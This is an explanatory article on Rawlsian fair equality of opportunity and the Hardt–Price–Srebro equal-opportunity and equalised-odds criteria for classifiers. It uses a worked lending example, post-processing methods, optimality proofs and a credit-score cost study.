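# Fair equality of opportunity in machine learning: equal error rates and Rawlsian alternatives

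## What do equality of opportunity and Rawls's fair version of it require?

Equality of opportunity is the ideal that morally arbitrary facts about people, such as their parents' wealth or the colour of their skin, should not decide who gets desirable positions. It rules out caste but allows a hierarchy of better and worse jobs, as long as people compete for the better ones on equal terms. Philosophers disagree about what counts as equal terms.

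Equality of opportunity came into machine learning through classifiers, programs that learn from past records to sort people into categories, such as those likely and unlikely to repay a loan. In 2016 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed an equal opportunity criterion for such programs, which requires that qualified people in every group have the same chance of a favourable decision. Decades earlier, the American philosopher John Rawls had defended a broader principle, fair equality of opportunity (FEO), under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social origin. Much of the argument about fair classifiers is over how far a criterion for one set of decisions can stand in for a principle that applies to a whole society.

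### Careers open to talents

The least demanding version in wide use is formal equality of opportunity, which requires that positions be open to all and that selectors judge applicants only on their relevant qualifications. Its slogan, "careers open to talents", goes back to campaigns against the privileges of guilds and noble birth. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, Richard Arneson applies formal equality of opportunity to markets. Firms must advertise their jobs, consider anyone who applies and hire the best qualified. Banks must accept loan applications from anyone and choose among them by expected profit. Choosing by lottery would break the rule whenever the selector could tell, at reasonable cost, who was better qualified.

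What counts as a qualification depends on what the position is for, so other people's prejudice can affect who counts as qualified. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an unprejudiced restaurant owner in a prejudiced town. Hiring a waiter from the despised minority would lose the restaurant repeat customers, so that applicant is less qualified by the owner's own measure. Arneson's solution is to exclude any qualification that consists in catering to customers' own violations of equal opportunity. Whoever builds a classifier faces a similar choice when deciding which outcome it should predict.

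Formal equality is also compatible with judging people by group averages. An employer who knows that absenteeism is somewhat higher in one group, and who finds individual checks expensive, may pass over everyone in that group. Arneson concludes that this practice, called statistical discrimination, need not violate formal equality, because the ideal does not require selectors to find the best candidate whatever the expense. Some legal systems forbid it on grounds of race or sex, and so require more than formal equality does. Since a classifier works entirely by statistical generalisation, formal equality is a rather weak constraint on it.

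The philosopher Bernard Williams showed in 1962 how little formal equality can amount to. He imagined a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, who for generations have come only from wealthy families. Reformers open the competition to everyone and select for physical strength. The wealthy still win every place, because the rest of the population is too undernourished to grow strong. The selectors do nothing wrong, since they reject people for being weak, which is relevant to fighting, and not for being poor. But the poor still have no realistic chance of being selected.

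In the encyclopedia's extension of the story, the state first feeds everyone properly, but wealthy children still have an advantage because they go to schools that teach swordsmanship. Then every school teaches it, but wealthy parents hire private tutors. A society could stop its reforms at some point and declare the chances good enough. Arneson presents FEO as the result of continuing them to their limit.

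### Rawls's principle

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) finds much the same fault in careers open to talents. Accidents of birth and upbringing still shape how much people end up with, even when careers are legally open and the market is free. He therefore adds the condition that two people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it should be equally likely to succeed, "regardless of their initial place in the social system".

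Talent here means native endowment, what a person has before any influence from family or school. Willingness is ambition and readiness to make the effort. Social origin is the class a child is born into. FEO allows talent and willingness, but not social origin, to affect how well people do. In Arneson's example, Smith has wealthy, educated parents of a favoured ethnicity, and Jones has poor, uneducated parents of a disfavoured one. If they have equal native talent and both come to want a career in science, FEO requires them to have equal chances of getting one.

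Rawls thinks fair equality of opportunity requires much more than fair hiring. He mentions laws that prevent excessive accumulations of property and a school system that evens out class barriers. He also admits that no society can fully achieve it while some form of the family exists, because parents influence how far their children's abilities develop and even whether they are inclined to try.

Developed talent, native talent and willingness to make an effort all cause problems when someone tries to measure them. A basketball coach picks players on developed talent, because a tall, well-coordinated person who has never practised is of little use to the team. But class has already affected developed talent. Native talent would avoid that problem, but there is no straightforward way to observe it. Willingness is no better, because, as Rawls himself says, family and social circumstances influence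 it.

On a strict reading, social origin is also narrower than most people would expect, because Rawls writes of class. The formal part of his principle rules out direct discrimination by race or sex, but race and sex can lower people's chances even when no selector discriminates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes schools that stream children into weaker classes on prejudiced assumptions, and children who never consider a profession because they see nobody like themselves in it. Some philosophers would broaden FEO to cover such cases. Computer scientists who borrow from Rawls usually want to compare races or sexes, so they need the broader version.

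Philosophers also disagree about how strong the principle is. Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter of Rawls, thinks it requires that everyone, especially the disadvantaged, have opportunities to develop their talents, but not that equally endowed people have equal chances. Arneson thinks this "looks like weak tea". Equal chances for the equally endowed fits the sentence from *A Theory of Justice* more closely, and FEO has that meaning from here on.

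### What Rawls ranks above and below it

A society could satisfy FEO perfectly and do nothing for people with little talent. The gifted would still take the best positions, and with them most of the income. Rawls does not think they deserve this. He describes the distribution of talent as a natural lottery, and says that people deserve their native endowments no more than a fortunate starting place in society. He would still have selectors choose people for jobs by talent, but he uses a separate principle to control how much the jobs may pay.

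This is the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged most. Entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled labourers, on this view, only if cutting those prospects back would leave the labourers worse off still. (Economists tend to call the principle maximin. Rawls avoids the name, which he keeps for a rule about choice under uncertainty.)

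Rawls ranks equal basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience, first, FEO second, and the difference principle last. The ranking is lexical, so a society may not give up basic liberties to make opportunities fairer, or make opportunities less fair to raise incomes at the bottom. Rawls concedes that the scheme is a great simplification. He also makes an exception for inequalities of opportunity that enlarge the opportunities of the people who have fewer.

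Rawls ranks opportunity above income because exclusion denies people a good other than money. Closing some offices to a certain group might conceivably make everybody richer, including those shut out. He argues that the excluded would still have a just complaint, because they would miss the self-realisation that comes from doing skilled and responsible work, which he counts among the main forms of human good.

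Arneson has argued against this ranking since 1999, including in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Suppose a society lets employers hire and promote as they please, but taxes incomes heavily and redistributes the money so well that its worst-off members do better than they would under any other arrangement. A firm then denies a talented woman a promotion because she is white and a woman. Enforcing equality of opportunity would help her but, as Arneson sets up the case, harm someone who is worse off and has little talent. That person did not choose to lack talent, just as she did not choose her sex. Arneson sees no good reason to put her claim first. He suspects that those who do so still half believe the talented have a special title to society's prizes, a belief that would be hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of the natural lottery.

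He also gives less contrived cases. Letting rich parents buy their children a head start violates FEO, but it might make many people work harder to become rich, to everyone's benefit. Policing family advantages closely enough to come near FEO could also use a lot of public money that might have gone to the badly off.

Defenders of the ranking reply that more income cannot make up for the loss of some goods. Taylor (2004) argues that FEO governs chances of self-realisation, that the difference principle governs consumption, and that any reasonable plan of life puts self-realisation first. Shiffrin (2004) suggests examining whether the reasons for giving basic liberties priority also support FEO. One candidate is self-respect, since a society that protects both liberty and fair opportunity may give its members firmer grounds for self-respect.

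Arneson answers that self-realisation also takes free time and money. He adds that if meaningful work matters so much, a just society should give everyone a real chance of some, including people who would lose any fair contest for it. Loi (2013), in *Taking Self-Realization Seriously*, also doubts that self-realisation can justify FEO's place in Rawls's theory, and argues that the same premise could support a difference principle without FEO. The strict ranking looks hard to defend against these objections. They leave room for the more modest claim that people shut out of a position for bad reasons have a complaint that money does not fully answer, and that this complaint should carry some weight against gains in income, though perhaps not always the greater weight.

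### Institutions and single decisions

Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, by which he means the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, including markets, property and the family. He begins there because these arrangements strongly influence what people can expect from life, starting from a position at birth that they did not choose. He says explicitly that the principles do not govern how someone distributes particular goods to particular, named people. He also warns that common-sense intuitions about such allocations may be a poor guide to designing a society.

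Rawls distinguishes pure from imperfect procedural justice. In pure procedural justice, no independent standard exists for what the outcome should be, so a fair procedure makes any outcome fair. If people make a series of fair bets, for example, the final distribution of cash is fair whatever it happens to be. Rawls wants an economy to work the same way, and FEO is meant to help make that possible. With the right institutions in place, nobody has to check that each separate transaction is just. A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice, because the defendant either committed the offence or did not, and no procedure is certain to reach the right answer.

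A loan decision is much more like the trial than the bets, because the applicant either would repay or would not, and the lender sometimes gets it wrong. Measures that count a lender's mistakes, such as the equal opportunity criterion, therefore suit a kind of procedure that Rawls distinguishes from the kind FEO is meant to secure. People can still apply his ideas to lenders, but they need to justify doing so.

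*Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) summarises the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's account of three places where opportunity matters. The first is single decisions about who gets a job, a university place or a loan. The second is development, meaning the schooling and other early chances through which people become qualified. The third is the range of opportunities a person has over a whole life. Formal equality applies only to single decisions, so Williams's warrior society satisfies it despite failing badly on development. FEO applies to all three, though most of its practical demands concern development.

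A decision that is fair in itself can still harm a person's prospects over their lifetime. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, imagine an applicant with bad credit whom a lender offers a loan only at an extortionate rate. The rate makes the loan harder to repay, the borrower defaults, and the next lender sees a worse record and sets worse terms. Both lenders may have judged the risk correctly. The paper also points out that by the time an automated system assesses someone, it is too late to give that person the chance to build up qualifications.

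### How a classifier sorts loan applicants

Suppose a lender has 200 applications, 100 from Group A and 100 from Group B. The groups can be any sets of people whose treatment we want to compare, such as people of different races, sexes or, to follow Rawls more closely, classes of origin. The facts the lender has about each applicant, such as income, debts and past repayments, are the features. The lender wants to predict the label, written Y, which here is whether the applicant would repay. A classifier learns from the records of earlier loans how features relate to repayment, then gives each new applicant a score that rises with the estimated chance of repaying. The lender approves everyone who scores above a threshold.

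Choosing a label requires judgement. Repayment is fairly easy to define, but for hiring, as *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, designers may have to define a "good employee", and no definition of that is neutral.

In Group A, 60 of the 100 applicants would repay, and in Group B, 30 of the 100 would. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the base rates. The lender approves 48 repayers and 8 defaulters in Group A, and 15 repayers and 7 defaulters in Group B.

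| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Repayers approved / refused | 48 / 12 | 15 / 15 |
| Defaulters approved / refused | 8 / 32 | 7 / 63 |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 15/30 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 20% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 48/56 ≈ 86% | 15/22 ≈ 68% |
| Share approved | 56% | 22% |

A real lender could not fill in this table, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The example assumes those outcomes.

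The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable label who get the favourable decision. For a lender, this is P(approved | Y = 1), the probability of approval given that the applicant would repay, calculated separately for each group. The rate is 80% in Group A and 50% in Group B, and the equal opportunity criterion would close this gap. The lender wrongly refuses the remaining applicants who would repay, 20% in Group A and 50% in Group B.

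The lender can also make the mistake of approving someone who will default. The false positive rate, P(approved | Y = 0), measures this as the share of people without the favourable label who still get the favourable decision. Here it is 20% in Group A and 10% in Group B. From the applicants' side, Group A does better, because both its repayers and its defaulters are more likely to get loans. Overall accuracy would show almost none of this difference, since the lender makes the right decision about 80 applicants in Group A and 78 in Group B.

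Positive predictive value is the share of people given the favourable decision who turn out to have the favourable label, or P(Y = 1 | approved). Of the 56 people approved in Group A, 48 repay, which is about 86%. Of the 22 approved in Group B, 15 repay, about 68%. A loan officer who cares whether approved loans are repaid will look at this figure, while a creditworthy applicant worried about refusal will care more about the true positive rate. Both measures have the same numerator, 48 in Group A and 15 in Group B, but positive predictive value divides it by the number of people approved, while the true positive rate divides it by the number who have the favourable label.

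Calibration is a property of the scores before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the favourable label equally often in every group. If 70% of the Group A applicants who score 650 would repay, then 70% of the Group B applicants who score 650 would too. We cannot tell from the table whether this lender's score is calibrated, because the table combines everyone above the threshold. A calibrated score can still produce unequal predictive values, for instance if most of the approved applicants in Group B are just above the threshold while many of those in Group A are far above it.

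Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires every group to receive favourable decisions at the same rate. The lender approves 56% of Group A and 22% of Group B, so it falls well short. Unlike the other measures, demographic parity does not depend on the label. If the lender reached parity by approving 56 people in Group B, at least 26 of them would default, since only 30 in the group would repay.

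If this lender applies one threshold to everybody and uses only features that bear on repayment, it probably satisfies formal equality as Arneson describes it for banks. FEO also raises the question of why only 30 applicants in Group B would repay when 60 in Group A would. Arif Khan and colleagues suggest treating base rates as a proxy for people's life chances. The proxy is rough, because an unequal childhood is only one possible cause of a gap in repayment. But suppose the gap here does come from worse schools and less family money in Group B, among people of equal talent and willingness. A classifier that made no mistakes would then approve 60 people in Group A and 30 in Group B. Its true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, but the inequality that Rawls objected to would be just as large.

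## How did Hardt, Price and Srebro turn equal opportunity into a rule for classifiers?

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro wanted a test for discrimination that requires no knowledge of how a classifier works inside. The test concerns a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that should not count against anyone. They rejected two existing rules, demographic parity and leaving the attribute out of the data, before proposing their own.

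### The two rules they rejected

Leaving out the protected attribute, or "fairness through unawareness", fails because other features usually reveal it. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses web browsing as an example. In the United States, visits to pinterest.com correlated slightly with being female, but not enough to identify any one visitor's sex. A browsing history contains many such clues, which together can identify a visitor's sex fairly reliably. A learning algorithm that would have used sex to improve its predictions can use these clues instead and produce almost the same classifier. Deleting the attribute can also do harm, for instance when the right medication depends on race because race correlates with an underlying cause.

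Unawareness also puts no condition on the results. The lender in the earlier example may have applied one threshold to everyone without knowing anyone's group, yet it approved 80% of the repayers in Group A and 50% in Group B.

Demographic parity concerns only one kind of result, the share of each group that receives a loan. Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to it that Cynthia Dwork and others had made in 2012. First, a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy the rule, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally, because a lender with few past customers from a group has little data to learn from and will tend to predict badly for that group. *Classification* describes the same problem in hiring, where the carelessly chosen recruits perform worse and leave their group with a bad track record.

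Some arithmetic shows how much demographic parity leaves open. For any group,

approval rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) uses this identity to show that the gap in approval rates does not determine the gap in true positive rates. Group A's approval rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. Suppose the lender satisfies demographic parity by raising Group B's approval rate to 56% as well. It could approve all 30 repayers and 26 defaulters, or it could choose 56 applicants at random, in which case only about 17 repayers would get loans.

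The second objection is that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ, as they do in the lending example. Hardt and colleagues think a perfect classifier could hardly count as discriminating, because its decisions match what people actually do. This objection is weaker than the first, since accurate decisions can still pass on the effects of an unequal childhood.

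Demographic parity also has a practical advantage. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that it needs no reliable record of true outcomes and that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it.

### Equalised odds and the equal opportunity criterion

The 2016 proposal compares people who have the same label. Write Ŷ for the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval, and G for the applicant's group. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ and G are independent given Y. In other words, once we know whether an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group tells us nothing more about the decision. For a yes/no decision and two groups, this comes to two equations:

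P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues think of Y = 1 as the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan or receiving a promotion. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group, but the criterion doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

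The lender in the example breaks both rules, while a perfect classifier would satisfy both.

Equalised odds allows approval rates to differ between groups, and usually requires it. If every group has true positive rate t and false positive rate f, a group's approval rate is f + base rate × (t − f). Groups with different base rates therefore have the same approval rate only if t = f. But a classifier with t = f approves repayers and defaulters equally often, so it does no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues reach the same conclusion graphically.

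Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found both definitions in earlier research on educational and employment tests that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered the equivalent of equalised odds in 1976. This research had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s, when testers had many competing definitions and no clear way to choose among them. Hardt and colleagues added a procedure, requiring little computation, for making an existing classifier satisfy either definition. They also proved that under some conditions no other method does better.

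### Correcting a yes/no classifier

The procedure is a form of post-processing, in which the lender keeps its trained classifier and changes some of the decisions afterwards. The new decision may depend only on the old decision, the applicant's group and chance. With two groups, the rule consists of four probabilities, because each group has one probability of approval for applicants the classifier approved and another for those it refused.

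The lender first works out which error rates it can achieve in each group. It can plot each policy as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The existing classifier is at (0.2, 0.8) for Group A and (0.1, 0.5) for Group B. Refusing everyone gives (0, 0), and approving everyone gives (1, 1). Reversing every decision gives (0.8, 0.2) for Group A and (0.9, 0.5) for Group B. By choosing at random among these four policies, the lender can reach any point in the four-sided figure with those corners, which is called the group's achievable region. No rule of the permitted kind can reach a point outside it.

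Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the two regions overlap, while equal opportunity requires only that they be at the same height.

The lender then looks for the rule that meets the constraints at the lowest expected cost. The expected cost and the constraints are linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) weight the cost of each kind of error by how common its label is. The 2016 paper's formula for scores leaves out these weights. The example has 110 defaulters and 90 repayers, so if the two kinds of error are equally costly, a rule that puts both groups at (f, t) makes 110f + 90(1 − t) mistakes on average.

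The best shared point is where the upper edges of the two regions cross. Group A's edge starts as the line t = 4f. Group B's edge, beyond its own classifier's point, is the line t = 0.5 + (5/9)(f − 0.1). They meet at a false positive rate of 4/31 and a true positive rate of 16/31, or about 13% and 52%. Each extra percentage point of false positives adds four points of true positives before the crossing, but only 5/9 of a point after it. The lender needs at least 110/90 of a point, or about 1.2, to break even, so it stops at the crossing.

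To get there, the lender keeps each Group A approval with probability 20/31 and rejects the rest. In Group B it keeps every approval and approves each rejected applicant with probability 1/31.

Under the equal opportunity criterion, by contrast, the lender makes the fewest mistakes when both groups have a true positive rate of 50%. It therefore leaves Group B's decisions unchanged and keeps each Group A approval with probability 5/8. Raising Group B's rate to 80% instead would require approving 60% of its rejected applicants at random, bringing the total to about 71 mistakes.

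| Average result | Original classifier | Equal opportunity criterion | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A repayers approved (of 60) | 48 | 30 | about 31 |
| Group B repayers approved (of 30) | 15 | 15 | about 15.5 |
| Group A defaulters approved (of 40) | 8 | 5 | about 5.2 |
| Group B defaulters approved (of 70) | 7 | 7 | about 9.0 |
| Mistakes (of 200 decisions) | 42 | 57 | about 57.7 |

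Under equalised odds, about 17 creditworthy people in Group A lose their loans, while the repayers in Group B gain half a loan between them. Critics call this pattern levelling down. Hardt and colleagues argue that their rules shift the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can respond by predicting better. The lender is worse off here, since its mistakes rise from 42 to about 58, but so are the repayers in Group A. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

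The result also depends on the assumed costs. If approving a defaulter cost more than about 3.3 times as much as refusing a repayer, the cheapest way to satisfy equalised odds with these decisions would be to refuse everybody.

### Setting thresholds on a score

A lender that has the applicants' scores can usually do better than one that has only the yes/no decisions, because a score carries more information. As the lender moves a group's threshold, it traces out the group's ROC curve, the plot of true positive rate against false positive rate. The achievable region is now the area between this curve and the diagonal t = f. If the curve has dents, the lender can fill them in by choosing at random between two thresholds.

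To meet the equal opportunity criterion, the lender picks a target true positive rate and finds the threshold that produces it in each group. It might choose 65%, raise Group A's threshold until only 65% of the repayers there pass, and lower Group B's until 65% pass there too. A continuous ROC curve includes every true positive rate between 0 and 1, so a suitable threshold always exists and the lender doesn't need a lottery. The best target is also easy to find. As the target increases, the expected loss of the best rule falls to a minimum and then rises, so the lender can compare two targets, discard those on the far side of the worse one, and repeat.

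Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because the groups must match on both rates. Fixed thresholds can do this only where the ROC curves meet, which may be only at the two corners, where the lender approves everyone or no one. Elsewhere, a point on the lower curve lies below the other group's curve, so the lender needs a mixture of two thresholds to reach it for that group. The lender refuses people in that group who score below the lower threshold, approves those above the higher one, and approves those in between at random with a fixed probability. In effect, this makes its decisions about the better-predicted group as inaccurate as its decisions about the other.

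In practice the difference between the two rules is less sharp. A ROC curve drawn from a finite set of records rises in steps, so two groups rarely have thresholds that give exactly the same true positive rate. Fairlearn, a Python library that implements the 2016 method, therefore usually has to randomise even to equalise true positive rates. In an example from its documentation, a classifier uses hospital records to predict whether diabetes patients will be readmitted. Women who score above 0.110 always get a positive prediction, and those who score between 0.096 and 0.110 get one with probability 0.37.

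Equalising odds between racial groups requires more randomness. The ROC curve for Asian patients lies above all the others, so the software ignores the score in about 45% of their cases and predicts readmission with probability 0.51. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2024), Small, Sokol and colleagues object that randomised thresholds are unfair to individuals, and propose probabilities that change gradually between the thresholds.

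Post-processing needs fairly little data. The lender sets the thresholds using statistics on how scores, groups and labels are related, and applies them using only each applicant's score and group. But this explicitly holds different groups to different thresholds, which Fairlearn's documentation warns might count as disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law.

### When post-processing is optimal

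A lender that retrained its classifier with fairness in mind might seem bound to do better than one that adjusts decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues prove that it cannot do better if the original score is as good as possible. The best possible score is the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows,

R* = P(Y = 1 | X, G),

where X stands for the applicant's features. Statisticians call this score Bayes optimal. The theorem states that, whatever the two kinds of error cost, some rule that uses only R* and G satisfies equalised odds at the lowest cost that any rule based on X and G could achieve. The same holds for the equal opportunity criterion, and for every other "oblivious" criterion, meaning one that depends only on how often each combination of decision, group and label occurs.

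The proof takes any rule that satisfies the criterion and builds from it a new rule that depends only on R*, G and chance. For each applicant, the new rule draws a set of features at random from people with the same group and the same R*, then applies the original rule to those features instead of the applicant's own. Everyone in this pool has the same probability of repaying, so within the pool the features carry no further information about the label. The swap therefore leaves the frequency of every combination of decision, group and label unchanged. The criterion and the expected cost depend only on these frequencies, so the new rule satisfies the same criterion at the same expected cost. Applying the argument to the best rule that satisfies the criterion proves the theorem.

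Real scores are never perfect, so a second theorem limits how much an imperfect score R̂ can cost. For each combination of group and label, and for each threshold, compare the share of people whose R̂ is above the threshold with the share whose R* is. The largest difference is the conditional Kolmogorov distance, d_K(R̂, R*). Then

E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)] ≤ E[ℓ(Y*, Y)] + 2√2 · d_K(R̂, R*).

Here ℓ is the loss from a decision, on a scale where no error has a loss above 1. Ŷ is an equalised-odds rule derived from R̂, and Y* is the best equalised-odds rule of any kind. If the distance is 0.01, starting from the imperfect score adds at most about 0.028 to the lender's average loss per applicant. The same bound holds for the equal opportunity criterion.

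The constant 2√2 comes from the geometry of ROC curves. At any threshold, the two scores' false positive rates differ by at most d_K, and so do their true positive rates. By Pythagoras, the corresponding points on their ROC curves are therefore at most √2 · d_K apart. The points for the two groups may shift in different directions, but the overlap of the new regions still contains a point within 2 · d_K of the ideal one. Moving by a given distance changes the expected cost by at most √2 times that distance, so the expected cost changes by at most 2√2 · d_K.

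Both theorems compare a rule only with others that satisfy the same criterion, so the best such rule may still be inaccurate or much more expensive than an unconstrained one. This happened for some criteria in the same paper's credit-score study.

### Imposing the constraint during training

The theorems also assume that the lender starts from a good probability score. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, including Srebro, show that post-processing can fail without one. Suppose that group membership matches the label for 90% of people, and the only other feature matches it for 80%. A classifier trained only to minimise errors will follow group membership and ignore the other feature, approving everyone in one group and no one in the other. Because its decisions reveal only group membership, post-processing can do no better than chance, an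 error rate of 50%. A classifier that followed the other feature would satisfy equalised odds with an error rate of 20%. This does not contradict the optimality theorem, because R* would have reflected both pieces of information. But Woodworth and colleagues find a similar failure with probability-like scores when the lender uses only simple models, and they conclude that in general the constraint should be applied during training.

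Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, developed a method for doing this with almost any learning algorithm. They write equalised odds as a set of linear constraints and treat training as a game between two players. One player chooses a classifier, and the other sets penalties for breaking the constraints. In each round, the first player retrains with new penalties on individual training examples, so that decisions that widen the gap between groups are penalised more heavily. The method still relies on randomness, because the final classifier picks one of the classifiers from these rounds at random for each decision. Up to a small error, this final classifier is the most accurate one that meets the constraints. The method needs group membership in the training data but not at the moment of decision, which is useful when a lender may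 not ask about race.

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such methods beat post-processing in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. Some models were trained in the ordinary way, some on altered data and some under fairness constraints, including with Agarwal and colleagues' method. In every task, setting group-specific thresholds on the most accurate underlying model matched or beat all the alternatives, whatever the size of the gap in error rates.

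Earlier comparisons often put post-processing at a disadvantage by requiring it to equalise error rates exactly while allowing competing methods to leave a gap. Cruz and Hardt's version allows a gap of up to a chosen size r. In one of their illustrations, allowing five percentage points removed the need for randomisation. The evidence is strong for tabular data, where standard methods probably come close to R*. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and their result does not help a lender that cannot use group membership when making decisions.

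### Use in current research

Researchers still build on Hardt, Price and Srebro's geometric approach from 2016. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose target error rates from the groups' ROC regions and then adjust a trained classifier to match those rates. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applies a similar construction to predictive values.

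The equal opportunity criterion is now a standard measure, which researchers usually report as the gap between groups' true positive rates. For the lender in the example, the gap is 30 percentage points. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* uses this gap as one of its two main fairness measures, and *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) calls it "a widely adopted group fairness metric".

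Researchers have also applied the measure to newer kinds of model. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) studied large models that are trained on many tables and can then make predictions about a new one without retraining. They evaluated these models on 132 tasks using demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. The most accurate existing models were also the least fair by these measures. Kenfack and colleagues' own model, which learns during its initial training to discard information about a designated attribute, reduced the gaps by 32–75% compared with the strongest existing model of this type, but its accuracy was 2–11% lower.

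Terminology is less settled when a label has more than two values. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that researchers name the extended criteria inconsistently, and that one version of "equal opportunity" is also called "overall accuracy".

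## What did the rule cost in lending, and what can it not detect?

The 2016 paper also estimates what each rule would cost a lender. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American TransUnion credit scores from 2003, taken from a Federal Reserve report to Congress. The scores run from 300 to 850, and higher scores indicate lower risk. The data cover four racial groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

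Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and at that score 82% of people did not default. The study therefore assumes that lending is profitable wherever the non-default rate is above 82%. On that assumption, lending to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. The benchmark is a lender that seeks only profit and may set a different threshold for each race.

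| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity criterion | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Using a single threshold cost the lender almost nothing, but among people who would not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed that inequality and cost the lender 30.2% of its profit, while equal opportunity cost 7.2%. Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default most accurately for white people, and equalised odds prevented the lender from using that extra accuracy.

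The percentages are illustrative. Someone with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of defaulting on some account, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account because this shows the difference between their two rules more clearly. Equalised odds is stricter than equal opportunity, so it can never cost less, but demographic parity need not be the most expensive rule in other data.

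### Who pays for poor prediction?

Hardt and colleagues argue from incentives that their rules shift the burden of poor prediction onto the lender. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to learn how to judge a small group, because if its score can't identify the good risks there, it refuses most of the group and loses little business. Under the equal opportunity criterion, it must approve the same share of repayers in that group as in any other. It then also approves many defaulters, and keeps paying for those defaults until it finds better information. Equalised odds gives it a stronger reason to improve, because poor prediction in even a tiny group limits how accurate it can be about everyone.

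The earlier lending example supports this. Suppose new data would let the lender predict Group B as well as it predicts Group A, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Without a fairness rule, the data would reduce the lender's mistakes only from 42 to 40, which is hardly worth paying for. Under the equal opportunity criterion, it would reduce them from 57 to 40.

But the lender might decide that the data cost too much, and then borrowers would share the burden. Most of the extra mistakes in the example involve refusing loans to creditworthy people in Group A. In the credit-score study, equalised odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters of every race to get a loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that people who get loans they can't repay also suffer, through fees, penalties and worse credit records.

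Corbett-Davies and Goel also deny that unequal error rates show a lack of information about one group. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and supposed that a court would detain everyone whose risk was above 25%. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the court would detain a much larger share of black defendants than of white defendants. Yet the estimates were slightly better at ranking black defendants by risk. The chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender was 76% among black defendants and 75% among white defendants.

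They then deliberately made the estimates for black defendants less accurate, by pooling high-risk and low-risk people and giving everyone in the pool the average. The gap in wrongful detention closed once the ranking was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agency that has to report a small gap, and doesn't bear the losses from its mistakes, could therefore meet its target by discarding information. The incentive argument holds in theory for a lender that does bear those losses, because extra information can't make the best rule that satisfies the criterion more expensive, so the lender has no reason to discard it. The 2016 study took the scores as given, so it provides no evidence on whether real lenders would respond by collecting better data.

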